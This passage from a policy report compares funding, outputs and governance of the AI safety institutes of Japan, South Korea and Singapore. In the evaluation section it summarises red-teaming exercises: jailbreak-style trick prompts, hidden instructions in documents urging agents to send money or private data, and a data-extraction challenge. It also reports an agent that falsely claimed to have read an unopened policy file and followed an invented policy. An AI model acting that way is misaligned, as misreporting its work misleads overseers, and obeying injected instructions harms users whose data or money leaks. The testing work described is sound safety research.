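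Tan credited past research spending with anchoring more than S$30 billion of investment by chip companies over four years. The companies invested their own money, and some might have come anyway for the ports, the engineers or the political stability. Tan's explanation also leaves out anything else the state offered them.

A government can attract a chip plant with a lower tax rate, a cash grant or cheap land. Japan publishes a ceiling for each plant it supports, and South Korea sets the rate of its tax credit in law, so outsiders can estimate the support in both countries. When a state and a company keep their terms confidential, outsiders cannot tell how much support the plant received. For illustration, support worth 5% of the S$30 billion would come to S$1.5 billion, about as much as all the chip research money above, and 15% would come to S$4.5 billion. Any such support would be in addition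 to the research sums, which are therefore a minimum for Singapore's support to the industry.

The National Productivity Fund could be paying for some of this. The government added about S$3 billion to the fund in its 2025 budget to attract high-value technology investment, make businesses more productive and train workers (EDB, 2025). The fund is open to many industries, and EDB mentions AI and quantum computing among the areas it should help. The S$3 billion should not be counted as chip money, although chipmakers may receive some of it.

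### A total without double counting

The table gives two counts for each announcement. The lower one assumes that doubtful sums are part of a larger sum in the table, and the higher one assumes that they are separate.

| Announced | Purpose | Headline (S$ million) | Lower count | Higher count |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| February 2024 | Compute, talent and industry, over five years | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
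| March 2024 | AI compute | 500 | 0 | 0 |
| 2024 | Chip prototyping centre | 180 | 0 | 180 |
| October 2024 | Supercomputing, over three years | 270 | 0 | 270 |
| March 2025 | Chip and biomedical research facilities | 1,000 | 0 | 500 |
| January 2026 | AI research, 2025 to 2030 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| March 2026 | Chip research programme | 800 | 800 | 800 |
| March 2026 | National chip centres | 60 | 0 | 60 |
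| **Total** | | **4,810** | **2,800** | **3,810** |

Singapore has therefore announced between S$2.8 billion and S$3.8 billion ($2.2–2.9 billion) for AI and chip research since the strategy. Adding up the headline figures would give S$4.8 billion. Some of the real sums are slightly higher, because the government describes both of its big AI programmes as "more than" S$1 billion. The money covers periods of different lengths, so the totals don't show the amount for any single year.

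Even the higher count is less than the maximum Japanese grant for TSMC's first Kumamoto plant, about S$4.1 billion at the exchange rates used here. Singapore has far fewer people than Japan, and it is paying for research rather than a factory.

Singapore's S$25 billion research plan, RIE2025, is often cited alongside these much smaller figures. The government added S$2 billion to it in 2024. International Science Council (2026) describes AI as a central pillar of the plan, but the plan funds research in every field. It already includes the chip prototyping centre, part of the AI research money and the grant that supports the safety institute.

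### Why S$10 million a year is not the institute's budget

The S$50 million grant averages S$10 million (about $7.7 million) a year over five years, but it also pays for work on privacy and digital identity. The average therefore doesn't show whether Singapore's institute has more money than South Korea's, which has about $6.4 million in 2026.

The Digital Trust Centre has four research areas, and only one, evaluating whether digital products and services deserve trust, explicitly covers testing AI. An equal split of the centre's money would give that area S$2.5 million a year, less than a third of the Korean institute's budget. Actual spending on AI safety could be higher, since the centre's privacy research now includes language models and the centre may have moved money towards AI after becoming the safety institute.

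The dates cause a second problem, because nearly 20 of the grant's 60 months had passed when the institute opened. If the centre had spent the money evenly, it would have used about S$16 million by then and had S$34 million left for all its work over the next 40 months. Research centres usually spend slowly at first because they have to recruit, so more may have been left.

On the other hand, S$10 million leaves out IMDA's share of the safety work. The Singapore AI Safety Institute has used Moonshot, IMDA's testing tool, in tests with foreign institutes, and the S$50 million doesn't necessarily cover IMDA's staff and software. The institute's budget could therefore be well below S$10 million a year, or above it with IMDA's part included.

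Companies also contribute. Mastercard has run a joint laboratory with the university since 2022, and Ant International, a payments company, has a five-year partnership with the university on privacy technology. The centre lists both companies as partners. Their work is closer to secure payments and data sharing than to tests of dangerous AI, but it adds researchers and equipment that the public grant doesn't fund.

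The number of staff is just as hard to determine. The only headcount on the institute's website is a target of training 100 research specialists, who are not its employees. The centre's website, for example, quotes three doctoral students who held its scholarships from 2022 to 2026, one of whom studied privacy in the use of AI. Such graduates may well work on AI safety later, but counting them as staff could make the institute look several times bigger than it is. A fair count would require knowing how many hours people at both organisations spend on safety.

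### When the grant ends in 2027

The centre's five-year period began on 1 October 2022, so it should end on 30 September 2027. The start date comes from the centre's website, which gives no end date, and the five-year length comes from IMDA's original announcement. The period could be extended, especially if the centre has money left.

Until then, the institute has an advantage over Japan's, which receives one-off funding. A five-year grant lets a centre take on doctoral students and offer researchers contracts of a useful length.

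In its May 2026 update, the ministry promised to build up testing, assurance and safety capabilities as AI risks become more complex, but it did not say how much it would spend. Teo had said in January that her ministry was considering whether to repeat the international meeting of AI safety scientists that Singapore hosted in 2025.

The AI research plan is an obvious source of money for the institute because it runs until 2030 and includes responsible AI, but it is meant for new research centres that work on long-term, difficult questions. The institute also has to test current models, often with foreign partners and to a deadline. Professors who apply for research grants have little reason to do this testing, since it produces few papers. If the research plan replaced the trust grant, IMDA would probably have to pay for the tests from its own budget. Renewing the Digital Trust Centre's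 grant would avoid that problem, but it would again combine money for AI safety with money for identity and payments unless the government gave the institute its own budget line.

### Who pays for the AI Verify Foundation

The AI Verify Foundation, which IMDA set up in 2023 to develop its testing tools, tripled its membership in a year to 200 companies, according to IMDA's 2024/25 annual report.

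The AI Verify Foundation's published charter sets out who governs the foundation, but it gives no membership fee and mentions no state grant. Companies join as "premier" or "general" members, and a separate agreement with each company sets out its benefits and duties. The foundation has its own staff and gives away its software under a free licence, so IMDA, the members or both presumably cover its costs, in cash or by lending engineers.

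Under the foundation's charter, each premier member appoints one person to the governing committee, and only these representatives vote. They guide the foundation's strategy and decide which tools it should develop, and their meetings are confidential. At launch, five of the seven premier members were American technology companies, and five votes were enough to change the charter. The five companies could therefore have changed it even if the other two members, IMDA and the state-linked company Aicadium, had both voted against them.

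In practice, IMDA created the foundation and supplied its main product, so the companies would gain little by overruling IMDA. But the missing accounts matter when comparing public money. If IMDA pays for most of the foundation, the foundation's budget should be counted in Singapore's safety spending. If the companies pay for most of it, Singapore gets testing tools at little public cost, and companies that sell AI help pay for testing it.

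### Responsible AI inside a research plan

The Digital Trust Centre's grant may not be Singapore's largest source of money for safety research. The S$1 billion research plan will create centres of excellence in priority areas, which the ministry lists as responsible AI, resource-efficient AI, new AI methods and general-purpose AI. Lee describes responsible AI as designing systems that guard against malicious use, such as producing harmful content, which most people would call safety research.

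Responsible AI's share is one of the allocations that the ministry won't disclose. If a third of the S$1 billion went to fundamental research and the four areas shared it equally, responsible AI would receive about S$83 million, or S$17 million a year, far more than the trust grant provides for all its purposes. If it got 1% of the plan, it would receive S$2 million a year. An outside estimate that starts at S$10 million a year for safety could therefore rise to S$12 million or S$27 million, depending on the share assumed.

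In Singapore, AI safety is a topic within a programme to improve the country's AI research. Japan and South Korea separate safety from other AI spending to some extent. Japan's Cabinet Office lists AI governance and AI development under separate headings, and South Korea's science ministry has classified part of its AI budget as safety and trust. These categories are debatable, but critics can see the sums and argue that they should be divided differently.

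Publishing the four allocations would help but wouldn't fully separate safety spending from industrial support, because one project can serve both purposes. A method that stops a chatbot from giving harmful answers makes it safer and also easier to sell to a bank. A centre for new AI methods might study both how to make autonomous agents more capable and how they fail. Sorting money by purpose works reasonably well for a chip factory but is difficult for projects like these. The safety institute's host is also supposed to help industry go digital.

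There is a good case for keeping the two kinds of research together, because people who build models often know best where the models go wrong, and a small country can't staff a separate laboratory for every topic. The ministry defends its secrecy by saying that it needs to respond to new opportunities and changing needs, with experts deciding where the money should go. That flexibility would let it move money quickly to a newly discovered risk, but it could also move money away from safety just as quickly, and parliament might not notice.

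The ministry could stay flexible by not fixing the shares in advance and still publish what it has already spent. If it listed the new research centres with each one's grant and projects, outsiders could classify the spending themselves. Lee reports that each new centre will receive more money than the 60 or so AI centres that companies already run with the government, and that there will be fewer of them, so classifying them would not take long.

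## What the three institutes produced with these resources

Between late 2024 and 2026, the institutes of Japan, South Korea and Singapore helped test AI models in eleven languages, wrote guides for companies and released free testing software. Tests of leading models before their release are harder to find.

### Three joint exercises

The international network published three joint exercises between November 2024 and July 2025. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) found no later exercises.

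| | Pilot | Language exercise | Agent exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | November 2024 | February 2025, in full in June | July 2025 |
| Leads | US, UK, Singapore | Singapore and Japan; UK for cybersecurity | Singapore; UK for cybersecurity |
| Models | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 | two unnamed models; two more for cybersecurity |
| Languages | 14 in one of the tests | 10 | 9 |
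| Test items | three public benchmarks | 699 prompts per language, plus cybersecurity | 156 tasks per language, plus 119 in cybersecurity |
| Scoring, outside cybersecurity | software, against known answers | one AI model, then people | two AI models and people |

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) ran the pilot to compare testing procedures, using school maths problems and reading questions that were probably too easy for current models. On the maths problems, Singapore's team first measured 89.9%, against 94.8% for the British team and 96.4% for the American one. The teams shared their code and found that they had set different limits on answer length and that their software extracted the results differently. After a correction, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%. On the reading test, the American team put more work into its instructions to the model and got a score more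 than nine points above the British one. South Korea's institute opened a week after the pilot's results were published, and the network did not record what Japan's institute contributed.

*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the language exercise, which tested whether two models' safeguards hold outside English. Testers asked for help with violent and non-violent crime, privacy violations and plagiarism, and tried to trick the models into ignoring their instructions. A third model graded the answers, which were then reviewed by native speakers, whose verdict counted when they disagreed with it. More than 80% of one model's answers were acceptable, and more than 60% of the other's. Results in other languages were within about 10–15% of those in English. Both models did worst against trick prompts. In Malay, Mandarin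 and several other languages, they sometimes gave a warning followed by part of the harmful instructions.

Adan and colleagues report that the grading model disagreed with human reviewers on 18.9% of answers in Japanese, the highest rate of any language, and on 15.0% in Telugu. Using the model alone would therefore have changed nearly one in five of the Japanese verdicts. However, the published results come from a single run in each language, most languages had few reviewers, and some translated prompts kept English names or foreign references that a local user would be unlikely to type.

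In the cybersecurity part, the British institute ran two sets of hacking problems on Mistral Large, totalling about 130,800 attempts. Japan and South Korea translated the problems to test whether the model's abilities changed with the language, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025).

The agent exercise covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Some tasks were openly malicious, such as finding a fake passport. Others were innocent but contained a trap, such as a password in a file of tweets to post. In others, a document or website contained a hidden instruction to send money or private data to a stranger. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the larger model passed 46% of the tasks on average and the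 smaller one 23%.

Those figures partly reflect how well the agents carried out tasks, because an agent could also fail by refusing an innocent task or using its tools incorrectly. In English, about 30% of innocent tasks failed because of errors in execution. Mistakes in translating the tools' code caused some of the failures. With 156 tasks and a single run, a gap of two percentage points is about three tasks. The two grading models' verdicts differed from human verdicts on 15% to 41% of tasks, depending on the model and the language, and were usually too lenient.

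### Who ran the models

Singapore led part of all three exercises and ran models in each. Japan helped lead the language exercise, translated its questions and ran its own tests in Japanese. In the later agent exercise, Adan and colleagues found records of Japan translating, checking and analysing, but not of it running a model. South Korea only translated, reviewed and analysed answers in the language exercise, but ran its own experiments in the agent exercise. It tested six open-weight models (models that anyone can download) of different sizes and found that larger ones were usually safer, and that changing how randomly a model picks its words made no significant difference.

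These roles come from published reports, which may describe the leaders' work more fully than everyone else's. The roles still matter for judging what an institute could do alone, because the leaders also ran the main tests and built the scoring tools. An institute that reviews answers from someone else's test learns about the model, but it may be unable to repeat the test on the next model.

### Why language tests suit a small institute

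The language exercise needed little computing power. Running 699 prompts in ten languages on two models would produce about 14,000 answers. If each prompt and its answer total 1,000 tokens, at $10 per million tokens, the test would cost about $140. If a reviewer needs two minutes per answer, reading them all would take about 470 hours, or nearly twelve working weeks. The main constraint is therefore the supply of fluent reviewers, whom a small institute in Tokyo or Seoul can find more easily than a large one in London.

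Agent tests that imitate office work can also be cheap. Most of the effort goes into inventing believable emails, calendars and company records, and the institute can use the internet to reach models running on other people's machines.

Hacking tests are more expensive. In the agent exercise, testers gave each agent ten attempts at each of 40 difficult problems, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. At the same assumed price, this could cost up to $10,000 for one model, and the testers then repeated the tests with different settings. The British, European and Australian teams ran these tests, and South Korea helped to analyse the results.

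### The same agents in two laboratories

Some agents in the joint exercise noticed that they were in a simulation. Singapore and South Korea attributed this to details such as the address bob@example.com, and together built a more realistic test. The new test covered routine work in which nobody attacks the agent. In one task, the agent had to arrange a meeting with another company and summarise their previous meeting. The notes included a reminder to consider suing that company. The agent had to pass the reminder on to colleagues without revealing it to the other company.

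Each institute ran the tests in its own set-up. In the first round, which had 11 tasks and 660 runs, the best model did everything correctly and safely in 39% of Singapore's runs and 8% of South Korea's, according to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (2026). The institutes attributed the gap to differences in their set-ups. People checked a tenth of the runs and disagreed with the grading model on 18% of the safety verdicts. In one run, an agent could not open a file containing the data-sharing policy, but it reported having read the file and followed a policy it had made up.

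For the second round, the institutes used 12 tasks, half of them written by each side, and a total of 720 runs. The best model's share of fully correct and safe runs still depended on the set-up:

| Tasks written by | In Singapore's set-up | In South Korea's set-up |
|---|---:|---:|
| Singapore | 58% | 35% |
| South Korea | 36% | 32% |

In *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents in Realistic Scenarios*, Baek, Noh and colleagues (2026) report that none of the three models handled every run correctly and safely. They conclude that testers should score safety separately from success, because an agent can finish a job and still leak data. An agent that never wrote the email couldn't leak data in it, so the institutes left those cases out of the safety score.

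This report is probably the best value for money in the three institutes' published work. Four people from each institute wrote it, and the Korean testing team had only six members in September 2026. Running the same tasks twice showed that a score from one laboratory can be badly misleading. A richer institute working alone could easily have missed this.

The test has two weaknesses. One model both played the human user and graded the agents, so any misunderstanding of a task could affect both roles. The institutes also didn't name the models, so a company choosing an agent for its personnel department can't use the results to avoid the worst one.

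### Guides, tools and standards

Some work that people associate with the institutes came from their hosts, partners or contractors:

| Output | Who did the work |
|---|---|
| Japan: guides to evaluation and red teaming | the institute |
| Japan: free evaluation tool | contractors such as NEC, for the institute |
| Japan: 48 of the 699 prompts in the language exercise | National Institute of Informatics |
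| Japan: AI Guidelines for Business | two ministries, with the institute helping to run the study group |
| South Korea: data-leak tests | the institute, with Singapore's |
| South Korea: international standard for testing AI | ETRI's standards researchers and a testing company |
| Singapore: joint tests with other institutes | the institute, which includes part of IMDA |
| Singapore: tests of companies' AI products | the AI Verify Foundation, with outside testers |

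**Japan** has published the most material for companies. Its evaluation guide lists ten aspects of safety to check. Its red-teaming guide explains who should attack a system, when to do it and how to turn the results into a plan for improvement. In March 2025 the institute added detailed procedures to the red-teaming guide, based on a trial with a prototype. The evaluation tool, released that September, turns both guides into questions and test data. It was designed to run automatic tests with existing free software, such as the British institute's Inspect, which left more money for the Japanese material. Some of the planned checks cover paperwork, such as whether a developer has written a document describing the system.

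About ten companies joined a task force in October 2025 to advise on improving the tool, and around 100 people attended its public meeting in February. More than 30 organisations, mainly private companies, take part in the institute's working groups on robots, healthcare, data quality and certification, according to J-AISI. These figures show interest, but not how many companies have used the tool to find and fix a fault.

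The benchmark consortium also began in October 2025. Its subcommittees spent the rest of the fiscal year on design and sample data, according to Japan AISI. In May 2026, the institute's director presented what appears to be the same project, under the name JAI-Trust, as the foundation for the institute's future tests (Murakami (2026), in *JAI-Trust*). The plan is for companies and the government to write the benchmarks together and for the government to learn to run them itself.

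Other publications from the Japanese institute have less to do with testing. A guide from March 2026 advises companies on appointing a chief AI officer and covers training, procurement and how to get the best return on AI. Such advice may be useful, but consultants can also write it, and an institute of about 30 people has to limit what it takes on. The institute's work on formal standards is closer to its purpose. Staff members chaired the committees that drafted two Japanese AI standards and serve as secretaries to groups in the international standards system.

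**South Korea's** best-known standard is ISO/IEC TS 42119-2, which describes how to test an AI system's data, performance and bias. The international standards bodies published it in November 2025. According to ETRI, its standards researcher Jeon Jong-hong proposed the standard and edited it with Stuart Reid of STA Testing Consulting. The safety institute did not produce it. The work took five years, so it began long before the institute opened, and research projects on medical devices funded it. Jeon is also editing an international standard for red teaming, due in December 2027. The institute may benefit from having these specialists in the same organisation, but counting their work as its own would greatly overstate what its budget produced.

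Eight employees of the two institutes wrote the data-leak report, with no co-authors from the companies and universities in the institute's consortium. Besides its partnership with Scale AI, the institute's most visible work abroad has been with Singapore.

**Singapore's** institute has the widest range of foreign partners. Besides its work with South Korea, it worked with Japan's institute to translate local safety benchmarks and with Canada's to study whether grading models are consistent across languages. The institute says it also studies emotional dependence on AI and whether people leave too much of their thinking to AI. The university side holds the research agreements with Mastercard and Ant International.

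Singapore ran the language and agent exercises on Moonshot, IMDA's testing tool. The software is free, so others can repeat the tests. The institute has also published its data-leak tasks.

IMDA also invites outsiders to attack AI systems. In late 2024 it ran a challenge with the organisation Humane Intelligence in which more than 350 people from nine countries tested four language models for bias, according to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*. In the 2026 challenge, over 80 participants from 14 Asian countries tried to make AI applications reveal private data. IMDA's *SG AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge 2026 Key Observations* (2026) reports that simple prompts were often enough and that the applications could behave differently depending on the language. Japan's institute brought private security companies to the event,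 so it trained people in other countries too.

The Global AI Assurance Pilot was open only to applications that used a generative model and that customers were already using or soon would be. It aimed to agree on how to test such applications and to help create a market for outside testing, according to the AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems*. The pilot's main lesson was that testing an application is very different from testing the model inside it, as MLex's *Singapore's global AI testing pilot shifts from models to real-world uses* reported. For example, a bank's chatbot may leak an account number because the bank connected it to the wrong database, even if the model is sound. IMDA's AI Verify Foundation published the results, according to MLex's *Singapore publishes testing report, starter kit for generative AI apps*, so the pilot is more a product of Singapore's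 wider system than of the safety institute.

### Access to models before release

The pilot and the language exercise used models that anyone could download, and the institutes reached the agents in the data-leak tests through the developers' online services. None of these joint exercises depended on special access to unreleased models. Tests of released models can reveal faults, but they come too late to influence the decision to release a model.

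The American and British institutes had closer ties with developers from early on. In November 2024, the month of the pilot with Singapore, they also jointly tested an Anthropic model, as Hersey (2024) reported in *First steps for world's AI safety bodies overshadowed by US, UK uncertainty*.

Five months after signing its memorandum with Anthropic, Japan's institute published an annual report that mentions no test of an Anthropic model. Anthropic had held back its Mythos model because of its hacking ability, and in May 2026 Murakami cited that decision as a reason to test what such models can do. Murakami noted that the British institute was already testing various models and wrote that Japan's was working to be able to do the same. This is strong evidence that Japan was not yet regularly testing models before their release, and it fits the Cabinet Office's view that the institute mainly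 produced guides.

South Korea's institute has come closest to assured access to developers' newest models, but only with domestic ones. It got access to those through the safety evaluation in the science ministry's model contest, which the developers wanted to stay in. It is unclear whether the models were already public. As of November 2026, the institute still had no assured access to other developers' newest models.

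The evidence for Singapore is weaker because it rests on an omission. The institute's description of its technical work covers languages and agents but mentions no agreement to test unreleased models. A developer could still have allowed a confidential test.

Language skills may be the best thing the three institutes can offer in return for early access. Developers can hire their own hacking experts, but they may not notice that a safeguard fails in Malay or that their automatic grader misjudges Japanese. With early access, an institute could report such a fault in time for the company to fix it before any customer encountered it. Language tests would also need far less computing power than the British institute's hacking tests.

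## Industry ministries as hosts of the safety institutes

In all three countries, the bodies that fund or oversee the safety institute also promote the AI industry. There is no documented case of any of these bodies changing or suppressing a test result. But the institutes have published few results that a host would want to suppress, so their independence has not yet been seriously tested.

### Who appoints, pays and directs

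| | Japan | South Korea | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host | IPA | ETRI | Nanyang Technological University |
| Overseer | METI and the Digital Agency | MSIT | IMDA |
| Source of money | METI, with extra money from the Cabinet Office | MSIT | IMDA and the National Research Foundation |
| Who sets policy | a council of ministries led by the Cabinet Office | MSIT | IMDA |
| Industrial role of these bodies | IPA owns shares in Rapidus; METI subsidises chips and AI | MSIT pays for a national AI model; ETRI develops AI | IMDA promotes the digital sector |

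In Japan, the Cabinet Office leads the council that discusses government policy on AI safety, while METI funds IPA, which includes the institute's secretariat. The council consists of senior officials from twelve ministries and agencies, who also hear about the institute's plans and results. A steering committee of lower-ranking officials and partner organisations reviews the institute's projects. J-AISI's July 2026 slides list the institute's own director, Akiko Murakami, as the committee's chair.

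Under Japan's general law on public agencies, the responsible minister appoints an agency's head, sets its multi-year targets and assesses the results. The head appoints the staff. The institute's organisation charts don't show who chose Murakami, but the minutes of a government AI panel from April 2026 list Murakami under IPA, so IPA was presumably responsible for the appointment. Some staff work for both the institute and IPA. Nimura (2026), in *AI-IRS*, lists posts as chief researcher at the institute and as a member of an AI group in IPA's Digital Infrastructure Center.

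METI's control is therefore indirect but strong. The council can criticise a plan, but METI and IPA decide whether it gets staff and money.

In South Korea, MSIT funds the institute and ETRI houses it. ETRI's president publicly discussed a possible first director before the institute opened, which suggests that ETRI had a say in the appointment.

One of the Singapore institute's two sources of public money, the National Research Foundation, is part of the Prime Minister's Office. The institute belongs to a university, which gives its researchers some protection because academics expect to publish their findings. They still need a funder to renew their grant in 2027, and IMDA is an obvious candidate.

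### IPA as a shareholder in Rapidus

A 2025 amendment to the Act on Facilitation of Information Processing, which sets IPA's duties, gave the agency the power to invest in chipmakers. Under METI's outline of the bill, the industry minister designates the kind of chip that Japan needs. IPA, which houses the safety institute, has invested ¥250 billion in Rapidus and is now its largest shareholder.

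This double role is probably less of a problem than it looks. Rapidus will make chips for other companies, and the institute tests AI models. If the institute found that a chatbot explained how to make a weapon, Rapidus would be unlikely to lose an order. The government also keeps its chip money in a separate account, so a loss at Rapidus shouldn't directly reduce the money for safety tests.

IPA can now also guarantee loans to companies that install large AI servers. This could cause a more direct conflict, because some of those companies may also develop models. Suppose IPA guarantees ¥50 billion of a developer's debt, and the institute then reports a serious fault in the developer's model. Customers leave, the company defaults and the bank recovers half its money. IPA would owe the other ¥25 billion, nearly three times the one-off sum for strengthening the institute, and its managers could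 work out that potential loss before the institute published its report.

SoftBank leads the group that METI is paying to build a model for robots, and the government wants the institute to become able to test such models. A bad result would embarrass both METI, which oversees IPA, and SoftBank, which helped found Rapidus and now holds shares in it alongside IPA.

Ordinary rules could reduce these risks. IPA could appoint different managers for the investment and the institute, and withhold test results from anyone who handles loan guarantees until the results are published. J-AISI's July slides mention no such rules. They show that Murakami took on a group-wide executive post at the insurer Sompo in 2025, while running the institute, so any rules should cover outside jobs too.

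### Industrial aims in safety documents

J-AISI's *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート(AISI)概要と2024-25成果* (January 2026) described the Japanese institute's role as supporting public and private efforts to promote the safe use of AI. In April, Japan's Cabinet Office proposed a new purpose for the institute, which was to have the information and technology needed for trustworthy AI and to make Japan the world's easiest country in which to develop and use AI.

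By May, Murakami was presenting this as the institute's purpose. Murakami also said the institute would use voluntary rules to remove barriers to AI adoption. The English slides from July still have the older description.

The phrase about the easiest country is the government's slogan for its whole AI policy and appears again in the draft second AI Basic Plan. It is an odd purpose for a body that the Cabinet Office also calls a neutral third party. A cabinet can weigh ease of development against safety and defend its choice in public. If a testing body has both aims, it may do some of that weighing before it reports, and readers of its report won't know.

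The Cabinet Office derived three missions from the new purpose, and two of them are largely industrial. The institute should help good AI products and services spread, and it should use international standards to make Japanese companies more competitive. The third mission is to prevent AI from endangering lives, property or national security.

The planned work is tougher than this language suggests. In the same April paper, the Cabinet Office says it wants the institute to check whether new products could be badly misused and to supply technical information that would help keep high-risk products off the market, neither of which it did before.

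Industrial aims are more explicit in a plan, published by Japan's Cabinet Office, for METI's funding of the institute's guides and benchmarks. A diagram in the plan shows the institute's work leading to a single result, more private investment, but METI set no target for it.

If one of the new benchmarks showed that most Japanese models leaked private data, customers might postpone their purchases and investment could fall for a year. The benchmark would have worked as a safety test, but the project would be a failure if judged by METI's intended result.

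Japanese officials also raise economic concerns when they talk about AI safety. In March 2026, an official began a speech on what the government expected of the institute with how few people in Japan used generative AI. The share was 27% in 2024, compared with 70% in the United States and 81% in China, according to slides from Japan's Cabinet Office. METI's presentation at a safety symposium in October 2025 covered Japan's ¥6.7 trillion deficit in digital trade and its subsidies for computing power, according to slides from AIST (2025).

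The other two institutes have industrial aims as well. South Korea's institute set out to help domestic companies make their products safe, and Singapore's IMDA funded research on digital trust partly to win a share of the world market.

### What an industrial host can offer

Industry ministries already employ engineers, which helped Japan's institute open quickly. An institute in a justice or consumer ministry would have had to hire most of its experts from outside.

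Industry ministries that host safety institutes also know the companies. Murakami, for example, sits on the government's AI strategy panel with executives from the developers Sakana AI and ABEJA and the data-centre company Sakura Internet. A safety expert on such a panel can point out problems before ministers commit themselves.

These contacts haven't yet given the Japanese institute regular access to models before release, which is what it most needs from developers. Japan's AI law lets the government study cases in which AI has harmed people's rights, but some companies did not cooperate with its inquiries, according to *AI法見直しの骨子案、罰則は報告や命令に従わない場合に限る* (2026) on the news site 日本時事新聞. The companies' names and the subjects of the inquiries are not public, so this is only weak evidence that good relations with industry are not enough to secure cooperation.

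Supporters of industrial hosts can also argue that people will use AI only if they trust it, so a ministry that wants more AI use should want honest tests, because buyers would ignore an institute that hid faults. This is true over many years, but ministers often have shorter deadlines. A bad result would immediately hurt a minister about to launch a national model, while the damage from hiding it might come years later or never.

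### Conflicts, money and bad results

South Korea's contest to build a national model creates a more immediate conflict of interest than IPA's shares do. MSIT supports the competing companies, and its own safety institute has evaluated the safety of their models. If the strongest model did badly, MSIT would have to drop it, delay it or explain why the result didn't matter. The institute's staff might hesitate to put the ministry that funds them in that position.

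There is no sign that they have withheld anything. Without its link to MSIT, the institute might not have got access to the companies' models.

Competition for money inside a ministry is probably a smaller problem, because the institutes' budgets are too small to be worth taking. At the price in MSIT's 2027 proposal, the Korean institute's whole 2026 budget would buy 23 of the 10,000 GPUs the ministry wants. Neglect is more likely, because officials responsible for trillions of yen or won in chip and AI spending have little time for an institute with a few dozen people and may be slow to approve its posts or pay rules.

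It is harder to judge whether hosts discourage the institutes from publishing bad results. In its joint exercises, the international network named only models from American and French companies (Llama, Mistral Large and Gemma 2). Singapore and South Korea did not name the agents that leaked data in their own joint test. Both facts are consistent with a reluctance to criticise companies, especially domestic ones. But the network also left the models unnamed in its agent exercise, which the British institute helped to lead, so the practice isn't limited to the Asian hosts. Developers may have asked for anonymity, or the testers may have wanted readers to focus on the method.

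A host ministry that wanted to protect a company could choose which models the institute tests, or give it too few engineers to test them well, without altering any findings. Neither decision would produce a false report that a journalist could discover, so the lack of a documented case of interference is only weak evidence that the institutes are independent. The institutes could provide better evidence by announcing in advance which models they will test and when they will publish the results.

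The British and American institutes also belong to ministries that promote industry. Britain's is in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and the American one is in NIST, part of the Department of Commerce. Both have examined leading models before release, so being housed in an industry ministry doesn't rule out serious testing.

The American example shows that a government can redirect an institute without changing any of its results. When the United States renamed its safety institute in June 2025, it shifted the work towards competitiveness and national security, according to Japan's Cabinet Office. The new tasks included evaluating AI systems from hostile countries and studying how widely people use foreign AI. An institute that spends most of its time on foreign rivals will find more faults in their models than in domestic ones, even if every test is fair.

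Britain shifted its institute's focus towards security in the same year. By October 2026, as calls for regulation grew, Taylor (2026) was asking in *The UK's AI Security Institute* whether the institute was still fit for purpose.

### The proposal to bring in the Cabinet Office

Japan's governing party wants the Cabinet Office to share responsibility for the institute, and to pay it stable grants alongside METI, because the Cabinet Office already directs AI policy across the ministries.

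Joint responsibility would presumably let the Cabinet Office pay IPA directly, rather than through METI as it does now, and help set the institute's targets. If METI cut its own grant, the Cabinet Office could object or make up the difference.

Shared oversight also has drawbacks, because two ministries take longer to agree than one and each may expect the other to pay. IPA already answers to both METI and the Digital Agency, and this hasn't given the institute a secure budget.

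Parliament would have to change the law. The Cabinet Office hasn't named the law in question, but it is most likely the Act on Facilitation of Information Processing, the same one that let IPA invest in chips. The proposal has made little visible progress:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| December 2025 | The governing party proposes joint responsibility and stable grants |
| January 2026 | The Cabinet Office lists the change as a medium- to long-term task |
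| April 2026 | The Cabinet Office writes that the government needs to consider it by the end of spring |
| July 2026 | The draft AI Basic Plan names the Cabinet Office as the lead ministry for strengthening the institute, but its governance section doesn't mention joint responsibility |
| November 2026 | A working group proposes a larger legal role for the institute, apparently without joint responsibility |

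The November proposal concerns a different law, the AI law of 2025. A Cabinet Office working group wants companies that provide very capable AI to take safety measures and report serious harm. These companies would face penalties for ignoring the government's orders or requests for information. The same rules would apply to foreign services with enough users in Japan.

The group also wants the law to give the institute a larger role. It has not decided how large that role should be or when the bill should go to parliament, 日本時事新聞 reported. On 29 November, IT之家's *日本拟修改人工智能法* (2026), citing the Kyodo news agency, reported that the government had settled the outline of the amendment. A single bill could amend both laws, so joint responsibility may still return.

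The new rules would make the choice of host more important. Today a bad test result can lead to a critical report but not to a penalty. If the government used the institute's tests to decide whether to issue an order to a company, that would give the company a reason to lobby the ministry above the institute and its competitors a reason to suspect favouritism. This would be particularly awkward for METI if the company were SoftBank.

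The working group consulted six companies on 11 November. SB Intuitions, a SoftBank subsidiary, asked the government to limit what companies must report and to hold foreign providers to the same rules. Google opposed any duties that would apply before a company releases a model. Anthropic's Japanese arm supported binding rules for the most advanced developers and wanted several countries to accept the same evaluation of a model. Other governments will accept a Japanese evaluation more readily if they believe METI had no influence over it.

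Joint responsibility would only partly address that concern. The Cabinet Office is hardly neutral on safety, since it proposed that the institute should make Japan the easiest country to develop and use AI in. The institute would also remain part of the largest shareholder in Rapidus unless parliament moved either the shares or the institute to another body. A South Korean lawmaker wants a similar move for Korea AISI, which would take it out of ETRI.

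Japan's new council on AI and digital reform, chaired by Chief Cabinet Secretary Minoru Kihara, first met on 22 October 2026, with the review of the AI law among its topics. Experts at the meeting asked the government to clarify who is in charge of AI regulation, according to 日本時事新聞's *AI改革会議の初会合議事録、有識者9人の発言判明 AIエージェントの契約や自治体の費用負担* (2026). The council plans an interim report by the end of December, but 日本時事新聞 expects the plans for stronger AI governance to take shape only after the New Year.

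## Safety and industrial spending in 2026 on a common basis

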